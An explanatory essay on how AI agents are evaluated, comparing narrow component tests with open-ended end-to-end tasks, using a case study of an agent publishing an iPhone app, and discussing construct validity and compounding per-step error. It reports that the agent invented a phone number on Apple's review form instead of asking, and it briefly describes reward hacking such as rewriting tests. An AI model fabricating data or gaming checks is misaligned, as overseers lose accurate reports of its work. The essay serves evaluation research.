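# Evaluating AI agents by component capabilities and by end-to-end open-ended tasks

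## What a narrow test and an open-ended task each ask of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file system. Companies, governments and independent researchers evaluate agents in two broad ways. They can give an agent many short, precisely specified tasks, each testing one skill, and have a program mark the results. Or they can give it one long, loosely specified piece of work, such as building a product or running a small shop, and study the result. People combine the scores from the short tasks to infer what the agent could do in a job, and use its performance on the long task to infer its separate skills, but either inference can be wrong.

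### Agents, scaffolds, graders and logs

The word "agent" has no standard definition. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, which centers on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, with Anthropic's, which centers on a language model directing its own process and use of tools. For evaluation, how an agent is built matters more than how it is defined. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that it has no memory between calls and no means of acting. Software around the model supplies both. It gives the model the current state of the task, reads the model's chosen action, carries it out, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the process. Evaluators call this software the scaffold, or harness, a term that also covers the prompts,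 tools, memory files and rules for retrying after an error. A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. The grader that assigns the score can be a program that runs tests or compares an answer with a key, a second language model that applies a written rubric, or a human expert. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Language models can grade free-form work, but their scores vary and need to be calibrated against human judgments. Experts set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive.

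The log, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the record of what the agent did, what its tools returned and what reasoning it wrote down. A log can differ from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's log may end with a message that the booking is complete, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only the database will catch a false message but miss how the agent went about the task. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives two uses for logs: understanding what a system can do and tends to do, and checking whether the evaluation worked as intended.

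### Scope, specification, length and grading

The distinction between narrow and open-ended tasks combines at least four properties, and a task can be narrow in one of them and open-ended in another.

Scope is the share of a job that the task covers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may write bubble sort, a textbook sorting procedure, entirely on its own but may only assist in preparing a lecture on algorithms.

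Specification is the degree to which the instructions set the method and the criteria for success in advance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, tried to measure something close to this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by scoring its tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or limited by some resource. According to *The length of horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Messiness also includes factors other than loose instructions, such as real-time coordination, but the gap gives some idea of how much tidier a test suite can be than the work it is meant to represent.

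Evaluators usually express a task's length as the time a person would need. METR (2026) cautions that its figures refer to the human labour an agent can replace, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents that succeed are usually much faster than a person. A long task need not be open-ended. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, each with a human completion time, in which every attempt is scored as pass or fail.

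The survey *Work Agents* (2026) divides grading into three choices: which result to inspect, which properties to judge, and how to form the judgment. Making a task realistic doesn't determine any of these choices. In one task from *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from companies' own work, the agent reads 24 résumés for an internship and picks six candidates. The criteria include a checkable requirement (an earlier internship of more than three months) and a vague one (passion for the technology). A formula still computes the score by comparing the six picks with the company's actual interview decisions.

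Four examples show how the properties combine. One multiple-choice question that Wiedmann and colleagues use is which element is most common in the Jovian planets, and a program checks the chosen letter. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, gives the agent a report and the surrounding code. A fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks no others. On a cyber range, a simulated computer network, the agent attempts a multi-step attack and can earn credit for each step it completes. Finally, an agent can take on a real project, such as getting a new app into Apple's App Store.

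| Example | Scope | Specification | Length for a person | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy question | One fact | Complete | About a minute | Answer key |
| Repository bug fix | One repair | Problem given, route open | Minutes to hours | Automated tests |
| Attack on a cyber range | A chain of linked steps | Goal given, route open | Hours to days | Credit for each step |
| App for a public store | A small project, from code to release | Goal given, route and quality left open | Several days, including review | Apple's reviewers, then researchers reading the logs |

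### Open-world evaluations

The App Store project is an example of a method that Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, set out to define. They place it at the far end of a gradient with five levels, on which each level costs more labour than the last and captures more of the work:

1. Single-turn questions, as in MMLU and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge in multiple-choice form.
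2. Open-ended chat, as in WildBench, where a model answers users' requests in free text over one or a few turns.
3. Agent benchmarks that grade only the outcome, as in SWE-bench or WebArena, a set of tasks for agents that use websites.
4. Agent benchmarks with log analysis, where evaluators also examine how the agent succeeded or failed.
5. Open-world evaluations, which consist of a few long tasks in or close to real conditions, judged largely by qualitative analysis.

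The same tasks can belong to different levels of evaluation depending on how they are graded. OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of professional assignments, to be graded by experts. But many published results come from GDPval-AA, a version that uses a language model as the grader and works much more like an outcome-only benchmark.

Kapoor and colleagues ask five questions to decide whether an evaluation is open-world. Does the agent work in a live setting, with real users, services or platforms? Would the task take a person days or weeks and involve many interdependent steps? Is there only one task, or few enough to inspect closely? May people step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested? Does the judgment rest mainly on reading the logs rather than on an average score? No single answer is decisive. For example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had agents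 write a C compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no live users. The project still qualifies because it was one long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment.

Open-ended evaluations can let people intervene because they aim to find the upper bound of what agents can do under favourable conditions, as an early warning of what may soon be common. Intervention would ruin most other tests. The drawback of these evaluations is that they are hard to reproduce and poor at ranking models.

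### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues ran their own open-world evaluation, the first in a series called CRUX. They asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the other work needed to publish the app: signing it with the right certificates, preparing screenshots and descriptions, hosting a privacy policy at a public address, completing compliance forms, and dealing with Apple's reviewers. The agent succeeded if the app was published. The team also counted how often a person had to step in, and separated unavoidable interventions from those caused by the agent's limitations.

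The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can operate a browser and keep a task going for days. The team gave it a virtual Mac with very broad permissions, a GitHub account, an Apple developer account and a Gmail account. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees, and the team held two dry runs that stopped short of submission. The team also told the agent about the evaluation and explained that avoidable requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep automated programs out.

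In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple took ten days to approve it. While it waited, the scaffold woke the agent every five minutes to check for news. The run cost about $991, nearly all of it spent on these checks, while building and submitting the app cost about $25. Partway through the wait, the agent, unprompted, delegated the checks to subagents and began keeping shorter daily memory files. The running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3 an hour.

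People intervened five times. Four interventions resulted from Apple's rules or infrastructure faults, including a security dialog that blocks simulated mouse clicks, a required human approval before release, and a crash of the scaffold's background process. The agent caused the fifth when it could not find the Apple developer account credentials the team had already given it and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the earlier credentials. The agent then found a working access key in the expected location and went back to monitoring the review.

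The team found another error only when they later read the logs. The agent had made up a phone number for Apple's review form, choosing one reserved for fictional use, when it could have asked for one. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their instructions may have encouraged this, since requests for help counted against the agent. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch does nothing and the screenshot in its store listing had visible formatting errors.

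The agent met the team's criterion for success, which shows that this model and scaffold could get a simple app into the store with a little human help. But the result is a poor guide to which of the agent's skills were strong. The app was deliberately easy to write, so its publication is weak evidence of programming ability. Kapoor and colleagues note in the essay version of their paper that Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so nobody saw how the agent would have answered one. The agent's record-keeping failed once, and a person's hint helped to repair it. It asked for help with the credentials but invented the phone number. Agents with very different strengths could have achieved the same result, such as one that wrote excellent code but had a bad memory, or one that wrote mediocre code but had a perfect memory.

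A failure would also have been hard to interpret. If Apple had rejected the app because of the phone number, someone who saw only the outcome might have concluded that the agent could not publish apps, even though nearly every step had worked.

Even with the logs, deciding why an agent failed takes judgment. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the lost credentials to poor memory management rather than a gap in capability, since the agent could authenticate itself once it had found the key. That seems right if the capability in question is logging in. But keeping track of where things are is a large part of running a ten-day project unattended, so the lapse does show a gap in that capability.

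### Validity

In psychological testing, a construct is the ability or quality that a test's designers want to measure, such as reading comprehension or skill at releasing software. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), held that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The result of the App Store experiment, for example, supports the claim that an agent can get a simple app past Apple's review, but gives little support to the claim that the agent writes good software.

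Construct underrepresentation, one of two major threats to construct validity that Messick described, means that a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability. The bar exam is a familiar example. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites a remark by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. The same problem arises when someone treats an agent's score on repository bug fixes as a measure of its ability to ship software, because the bug fixes involve no certificates, compliance forms or reviewer who may reject the work.

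Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability being tested. Scores can fall because a site shows a web agent a CAPTCHA, or rise because an agent finds the solution to a programming task online. Wiedmann and colleagues measured such influences on agents that had to find and operate published scientific models in four tasks from astronomy and genomics. They varied five things, including the information in the prompt, the time limit and the size of the language model. The information in the prompt had the largest effect, ahead of both the time limit and model size. Treating those scores as a measure of the language model alone would therefore attribute to the model differences that the prompt produced.

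In the same experiment, about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. This variance is random noise, whereas Messick used the term construct-irrelevant variance only for systematic influences. Averaging over repeated runs removes the noise but leaves systematic influences in place. An evaluator with only one run cannot tell the two apart.

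Whether a skill is irrelevant also depends on what the test is meant to measure. In Messick's example, skill at communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. CAPTCHAs are likewise an irrelevant obstacle in a test of programming but a relevant one in a test of unattended work on the web.

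Messick observed a tradeoff in testing people that also applies to AI agents. Long, realistic tasks take so much time that an examiner can set only a few, and so learns a great deal about one piece of work but little about the rest of the field. Short tests cover more of the field but don't show how the skills work together. Evaluators of agents therefore often have evidence from one kind of test and want to draw conclusions about what the other kind measures.

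This raises two questions. The first is what we can conclude about an agent's component capabilities from its success or failure on an end-to-end task. An end-to-end task is a whole piece of work, from instruction to finished result, and component capabilities are the skills that contribute to it and that a separate test could in principle measure. The second question is how confident we should be that an agent that does well on separate tests of programming, browser use, form-filling and memory will get an app into the store without inventing data along the way. A form-filling test that supplied every answer could not have exposed the invented phone number, because the agent made that error only when an answer was missing and asking for it had a drawback.

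## What counts as a component capability

People who take a task apart use the word "component" for at least three different things. A subtask is a piece of the particular job, such as submitting a form. A stage of work is a phase that most projects pass through, such as choosing a direction, carrying it out or responding to feedback. An underlying ability, such as planning or memory, is something an agent needs in many jobs and at many points in each. The App Store project that Kapoor and colleagues ran comes apart differently under each meaning:

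| Episode | Subtask | Stage | Underlying ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented a phone number | Completing Apple's review form | Submission | Noticing a missing fact and judging when to ask |
| The agent could not find its credentials | Checking the status of the review | Waiting for Apple's decision | Memory |
| The agent cut its running costs | Checking the status of the review | Waiting for Apple's decision | Managing resources |

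Dividing by subtask or by stage puts the lost credentials and the cost saving together, although one was a failure and the other a success. Dividing by ability separates them. It also groups the invented number with the needless request for credentials, which the other two divisions keep apart, because both are misjudgments about when to ask.

Subtasks and stages are easier to observe, because a submitted form or a decision from Apple marks where one ends. But knowing which stage an agent failed in doesn't explain why it failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents working on the central questions of two unpublished papers completed all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions. The agents might have lacked good hypotheses, misread their results, or stuck too long with a poor approach, and each would call for a different remedy.

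### Tasks, abilities and the speed of learning

The computer scientist Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguished task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a defined set of tasks, and its usual result is an average:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here π is the system, M is the set of tasks, R(π, μ) is the system's result on task μ, 𝔼 is the expected value over repeated attempts, and p(μ) is the weight of task μ in the average. The score depends on M and p as well as on the system. An agent that solves every small maze and no large one scores 90% on a set with nine small mazes for every large one, and 10% if the proportions are reversed.

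Ability-oriented evaluation aims to measure a property of the system that doesn't depend on the mix of tasks. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes this as relating a capability to the demands each task makes on it. For the maze solver, the useful result would be the maze size at which it begins to fail.

Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but need not be sufficient for any of them. Driving a car, for example, requires spatial ability but also much else. A test named after an ability can measure only part of it. Programs in planning competitions solve planning problems but cannot tell when a new problem calls for planning. Their developers decide that for them, whereas an agent on a long project has to decide for itself.

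Hernández-Orallo thought that task-oriented evaluation suited specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation suited general ones. *Just aware enough* (2026) argues that artificial systems don't fit neatly into these two categories, and that an evaluation should both predict performance on tasks and generalise to abilities. It cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, which says that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". By this definition, a model can succeed by luck without having the capability, or have the capability and fail because it didn't really try.

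A program without general ability can score well on tests designed to measure it. Hernández-Orallo recounts that in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of less than 1,000 lines that averaged about 96 on a dozen IQ tests, within the average human range. They had seen the kinds of question beforehand and wrote the program specifically for them.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives a general explanation of why such results mislead. Developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task by building in prior knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, not as skill itself. Playing chess well is some evidence of wider ability in a person, who had to learn the game in limited time with a general-purpose mind, but not in a chess program.

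Chollet's own benchmark, ARC-AGI, shows how hard it is to distinguish skill from efficiency. The first two versions consisted of puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation that runs the benchmark concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that developers had, deliberately or not, trained leading models on so many similar puzzles that the models had much less need to adapt. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours.

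The third version puts agents into unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of actions they take with a human baseline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so doubling the actions cuts the score for a level to about a quarter. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in this tradition may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Even so, Chollet's distinction applies to any test of a component, because a high score may show only that the agent's training covered similar cases.

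### Starting from the task or from the construct

Messick (1994), in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments*, drew a related contrast between task-driven and construct-driven assessment. A task-driven evaluator picks a performance worth observing, such as publishing an app, and then asks what skills it involved. A construct-driven evaluator first decides which skill matters, then what behaviour would reveal it, and finally which tasks would bring out that behaviour. To study how an agent handles missing information, a construct-driven evaluator might omit one required fact from each of several forms and vary how much time or effort it takes to ask for it.

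For some purposes only the performance matters, as when a company just wants its app in the store, and there is no need to assess components. But assessors more often use a performance to assess knowledge or skill, as Messick (1994) observed in *Alternative Modes of Assessment, Uniform Standards of Validity*. Messick also thought it misguided to praise performance assessments for avoiding separate skills, since component skills have a legitimate place in teaching. Kapoor and colleagues' first recommendation for open-world evaluations is to specify the construct, which brings some of the construct-driven approach into a method that starts from the task.

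### Three criteria

A component is worth naming if it supports conclusions beyond the task in which an evaluator found it. That suggests three criteria:

1. An evaluator can describe it without naming the task.
2. It recurs across tasks.
3. It can change while the other components stay fixed.

The second criterion comes directly from Hernández-Orallo's definition of an ability. The third is what makes a component separate. If two supposed components always improve and fail together, an evaluator loses nothing by treating them as one. Cases in which one fails alone can be evidence that they are separate. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) use such cases to distinguish learning from memory, though they concede that the two are hard to separate. A system that recalls old facts but cannot take in a new one has failed at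 learning, while one that takes in the new fact and later loses it has failed at memory.

Completing Apple's review form fails the first criterion. Responding to feedback meets the first two but may not meet the third, because an agent that fixes a crash reported by a user needs much the same programming skill that it needed to write the app.

An evaluator can describe the subtask of finding credentials again as a general capability, retrieving something the agent received or stored days earlier. Almost every long project requires this. The App Store run offers a little evidence on the third criterion. The missing access key was still in storage, so the agent had failed either to search for it or to realise that there was anything to search for. Burnell and colleagues call knowledge of what one's memory holds metamemory, and they class it under metacognition (a system's knowledge and control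 of its own thinking), not under memory. This one component may therefore be two, which need different repairs. Better files would help with storage, while an instruction to check the files before asking for help would address metamemory.

Keeping track of a budget also recurs widely, but it combines three activities: keeping a running total, estimating what the remaining work will cost, and changing the plan when the remaining money won't cover it. Keeping a total easily meets the third criterion because the scaffold can add a counter to each prompt without changing the model, but an agent with an exact total could still overspend. Estimating costs depends on knowledge of the particular work, and changing the plan is hard to distinguish from planning in general.

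Knowing when to abandon an approach is even harder to classify. All long projects require it, but it involves at least four entries in Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy: error monitoring, confidence calibration (estimating how likely an action is to succeed), cognitive flexibility, and inhibitory control, which includes suppressing habitual responses. It may also depend on the field. A programmer who quickly recognizes that a bug fix won't work may persist for weeks with a hopeless proof. If agents are similar, "knowing when to stop" refers to many field-specific skills, not a single ability that can be measured. An evaluator could test this by giving agents dead-end approaches in several fields and checking whether those that quit early in one field also quit early in the others, after controlling for their skill in each. Research taste, the judgment of which questions and methods are worth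 pursuing, raises the same difficulty.

The counter and the memory files belong to the scaffold, so the whole system can have a component capability that the model lacks. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole, partly because developers often don't disclose how its parts fit together. They admit that this has an odd consequence, like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If an agent can search the web, a test of its memory for historical events instead measures how well it searches.

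### Lists borrowed from human psychology

Some researchers start from an existing list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its components from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived mainly by factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The score gives equal weight to ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues favour narrow tests because a system can sometimes pass a broad task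 by working around a missing ability, which hides the gap.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They propose testing a system on each faculty with private tasks, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and plotting a profile of where the system falls in the human range. They show such profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they note large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public hackathon to build new evaluations.

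Both lists draw on research into human cognition, but they divide cognition differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put both planning and theory of mind (working out what others think) under on-the-spot reasoning. Burnell and colleagues put planning under executive functions and theory of mind under social cognition. Working memory is one of the ten abilities on the first list, while Burnell and colleagues treat it as a combination of memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Speed counts for 10% of the score on the first list and is not on the second. Only the second has an entry for metacognition, which includes two of the hard cases above.

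Lists made for agents also differ. Lassiter and Bent sort evaluations under environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced that the next ARC-AGI benchmark would require exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. By April, *ARC-AGI-3* listed exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The benchmark's designers meant it to test reasoning and not perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines the results. If that is right, a low score is poor evidence of weak planning. With so much disagreement, there is little reason to treat any of these lists as a discovery about how agents work.

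### Whether models divide along human lines

A more basic objection is that abilities found in people may not exist as separate abilities in machines. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers cannot apply Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to language models without distorting it, because models and people are different cognitive systems. It recommends starting from the models instead.

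*Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, separates two problems. The first is population mismatch. Psychologists calibrated the tests on people, so a question that measures an ability in people may not measure it in a model. In Hernández-Orallo's example, quick reactions in simple choice tests correlate with intelligence among people, but there is no obvious reason to expect the same of machines. The second problem is construct mismatch, where the ability itself may be an abstraction from human bodies and social life, with no counterpart in a model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that language models often fail in ways people do not, so similar scores may not come from similar processes.

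One reply is that a component only has to be useful for predicting and fixing failures, even if it doesn't correspond to anything inside the model. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not be relevant to AI, and their taxonomy covers what a system can do without specifying how. On this view, "memory" is a good component if a low memory score predicts which projects an agent will fail and improving its memory makes those failures less common.

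The reply answers the point about processes but doesn't resolve population mismatch, which is a problem about prediction. A psychologist can use a few word lists to estimate how well someone will remember a story because the two tend to correlate in people. If they don't correlate in models, a model's score on word lists predicts little except its score on other word lists. Which scores correlate in models is a statistical question. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how weakness in each faculty affects real work, and they consider it essential to test a system on the actual workflow before deployment.

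It is easier to check whether a repair worked. A developer can change how the scaffold stores credentials, rerun the project several times, and see whether the agent still loses them, even if "memory" doesn't refer to anything specific inside the model.

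## What the result of a whole task says about the parts

When an agent finishes a long task, an evaluator may credit it with every skill that the task seems to involve. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent did the task.
2. The task requires skill S.
3. An agent that does a task has the skills it requires.
4. Therefore the agent has skill S.

An agent that completes a task may have had help. In the App Store project, a team member's hint helped the agent recover its credentials, so the published app is not evidence that it would have found them unaided. An agent may also appear to succeed without doing the task, through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as rewriting the tests that check a program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a safeguard in which language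 models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the scores.

Few tasks require one particular skill. A designer might ask an agent to find the fault in a large program, expecting it to reason about the code, but the agent could switch off one part of the program at a time until the fault disappears. This is a legitimate solution, but it relies more on persistence than on insight. An agent with a search tool may also find a published answer. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 2,400 problems in scientific research, restricts most of its literature searches to papers from before a set date so that newer papers don't contaminate the results. Such a cutoff cannot remove what a model learned in training.

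Allowing an agent many retries undermines the third premise. An agent that finds the right answer one time in ten will find it in 88% of runs if it has 20 tries and can recognise success. Its success then depends more on recognising a right answer than on producing one. Bragg and colleagues point out that even a majority vote over repeated calls to a model can raise accuracy, at a higher cost.

A success shows that the whole system, including any tools, help and retries, had some combination of skills that was enough for the task. To conclude that skill S was among them, the evaluator has to rule out other ways of completing the task, either by reading the log or by blocking them in advance. A failure is harder to interpret, because a lack of any required skill could have caused it.

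### Several probabilities, one result

A simple model makes the difficulty precise. Suppose a task has n required steps, and the agent completes step i with probability pᵢ regardless of what happens at the others. Then:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

Two agents can have the same success rate on a whole task but need different improvements. An agent whose five steps each work 90% of the time completes the task 59% of the time, and so does an agent with four steps that work 95% of the time and one that works 72% of the time. Perfecting one step raises the first agent's success rate only to 66%, whereas perfecting the weakest step raises the second agent's to 81%.

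Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of this kind of data can determine the quantity of interest. A thousand more runs would give a more precise estimate than 0.59, but they would not show whether the agent has a weak step. An evaluator needs results from inside the task to find that out.

When a task requires every step to succeed, each step must succeed at least as often as the whole task does. An agent that completes the task 95% of the time therefore completes each required step at least 95% of the time. A low success rate on the whole task is much less informative about the steps. A rate of 5% could come from one step that nearly always fails or from 28 steps that each succeed 90% of the time.

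Even the floor applies to a step with its retries included, not to a single attempt. If an agent can detect every error and retry r times, a step with success rate p works with probability:

$$1-(1-p)^{r+1}$$

A step that works half the time has a success rate of 0.94 with three retries. If the task has four other steps that each succeed at a rate of 0.95, the whole task succeeds at a rate of 0.76, compared with 0.41 without retries. The 0.76 alone doesn't show that the agent gets one step wrong half the time. The weakness would reappear in work where errors are hard to detect or impossible to undo, such as sending an email to a customer. If the check that triggers retries misses one error in five, the same step reaches only 0.81.

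Early failures cause a different problem. An agent that cannot log in to a server provides no evidence of what it would have done there. If each step works half the time and a failure ends the run, then out of 20 runs, about ten reach the second step, five reach the third and only one reaches the fifth. A complete log doesn't help, because the later behaviour never happened. The few runs that get that far may also be ones in which the early work went unusually well. A successful run can also leave a skill unobserved, as when Apple's reviewers raised no objections for the agent to answer.

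### Small errors over many steps

The product of the per-step success rates falls quickly as tasks get longer. Over 32 steps, an agent with a success rate of 0.95 per step has a success rate of 0.19 on the whole task, while an agent with 0.99 per step has 0.72. An evaluator who saw only the totals might think the second agent had a skill the first lacked, when they differ by four percentage points at every step.

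Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation round to find the length of task that an agent can finish. If every step has the same accuracy p, and any error is fatal, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is approximately:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success over 5 steps | Success over 32 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
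|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 693 |

Raising accuracy on single steps from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. For the same reason, a sudden jump in the length of task that agents complete need not mean that they have acquired a new skill.

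AstaBench has results for both steps and whole tasks. In its hardest end-to-end category, an agent starts from a research idea and must produce working code and a written report. Ai2, which built the benchmark, reports in its *AstaBench update* (2026) that the best agent at the August 2025 launch often completed 60–70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. The test set has 40 tasks, so 3% is about one task.

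These two figures are compatible. If each step independently succeeded 65% of the time, an agent would complete an eight-step task only 3% of the time. The averages therefore fit an agent that was moderately unreliable at every step, but they also fit one that was excellent at two-thirds of the steps and almost always failed the rest.

In April 2026, Ai2 reported substantially higher end-to-end scores for newer models, after re-scoring the earlier results with a stricter grader that penalises fabricated findings and placeholder code. The update doesn't give a new rate of perfect completion. Its results show that an end-to-end ranking can be a poor guide to component rankings. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best end-to-end score, but GPT-5.5 scored higher than it in all three component categories, which were literature, coding and data analysis. However, a Claude model graded the end-to-end tasks.

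Opus 4.7 also scored 10.2 points higher end to end than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, while taking 54% more steps. It may have done each piece of work better or spent the extra steps checking and redoing its work, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### When one step affects another

The product model assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. Real agents violate this assumption in at least three ways.

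An agent can fail at a step and still succeed at the task if it corrects its error, as when it writes faulty code, sees a test fail and fixes the fault. Under the simple model, a 59% success rate on a task with five equal steps implies 90% accuracy at each step. If the agent later repairs half of its errors, its first attempts need to be right only 80% of the time. Self-correction matters more for recent agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the published version of METR's original paper on long tasks, compared logs of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked.

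Errors can also have a shared cause. If an agent misreads the instructions, it may get every later step wrong. In the extreme case, five steps that each work 59% of the time and always fail together give the same success rate on the whole task as five independent steps that each work 90% of the time.

Finally, errors can lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect at the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Failing a long task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill each step requires.

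Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models performed well with a long history if it was correct, but still did worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text.

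Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Agents that reason this way may avoid self-conditioning, but if they read a wrong figure in their own notes, they will still get a wrong answer, however carefully they calculate. The experiment didn't measure inherited errors of this kind, because it counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

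### The time horizon

Real tasks don't come with an agreed number of steps, so METR counts human working time instead. Contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve for the probability of success S on a task that takes a person time t:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The value h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β determines how steeply success falls.

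Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve that connects the horizon to the product model. He assumed a constant hazard rate: for each minute of human work in the task, the agent has the same chance of failing, no matter how far it has got. Success then declines like radioactivity:

$$S(t)=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

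Under the constant-hazard model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was about a quarter (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons across AI models. People, by contrast, did better on long tasks than a constant hazard implies. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the graph mixed people of different abilities.

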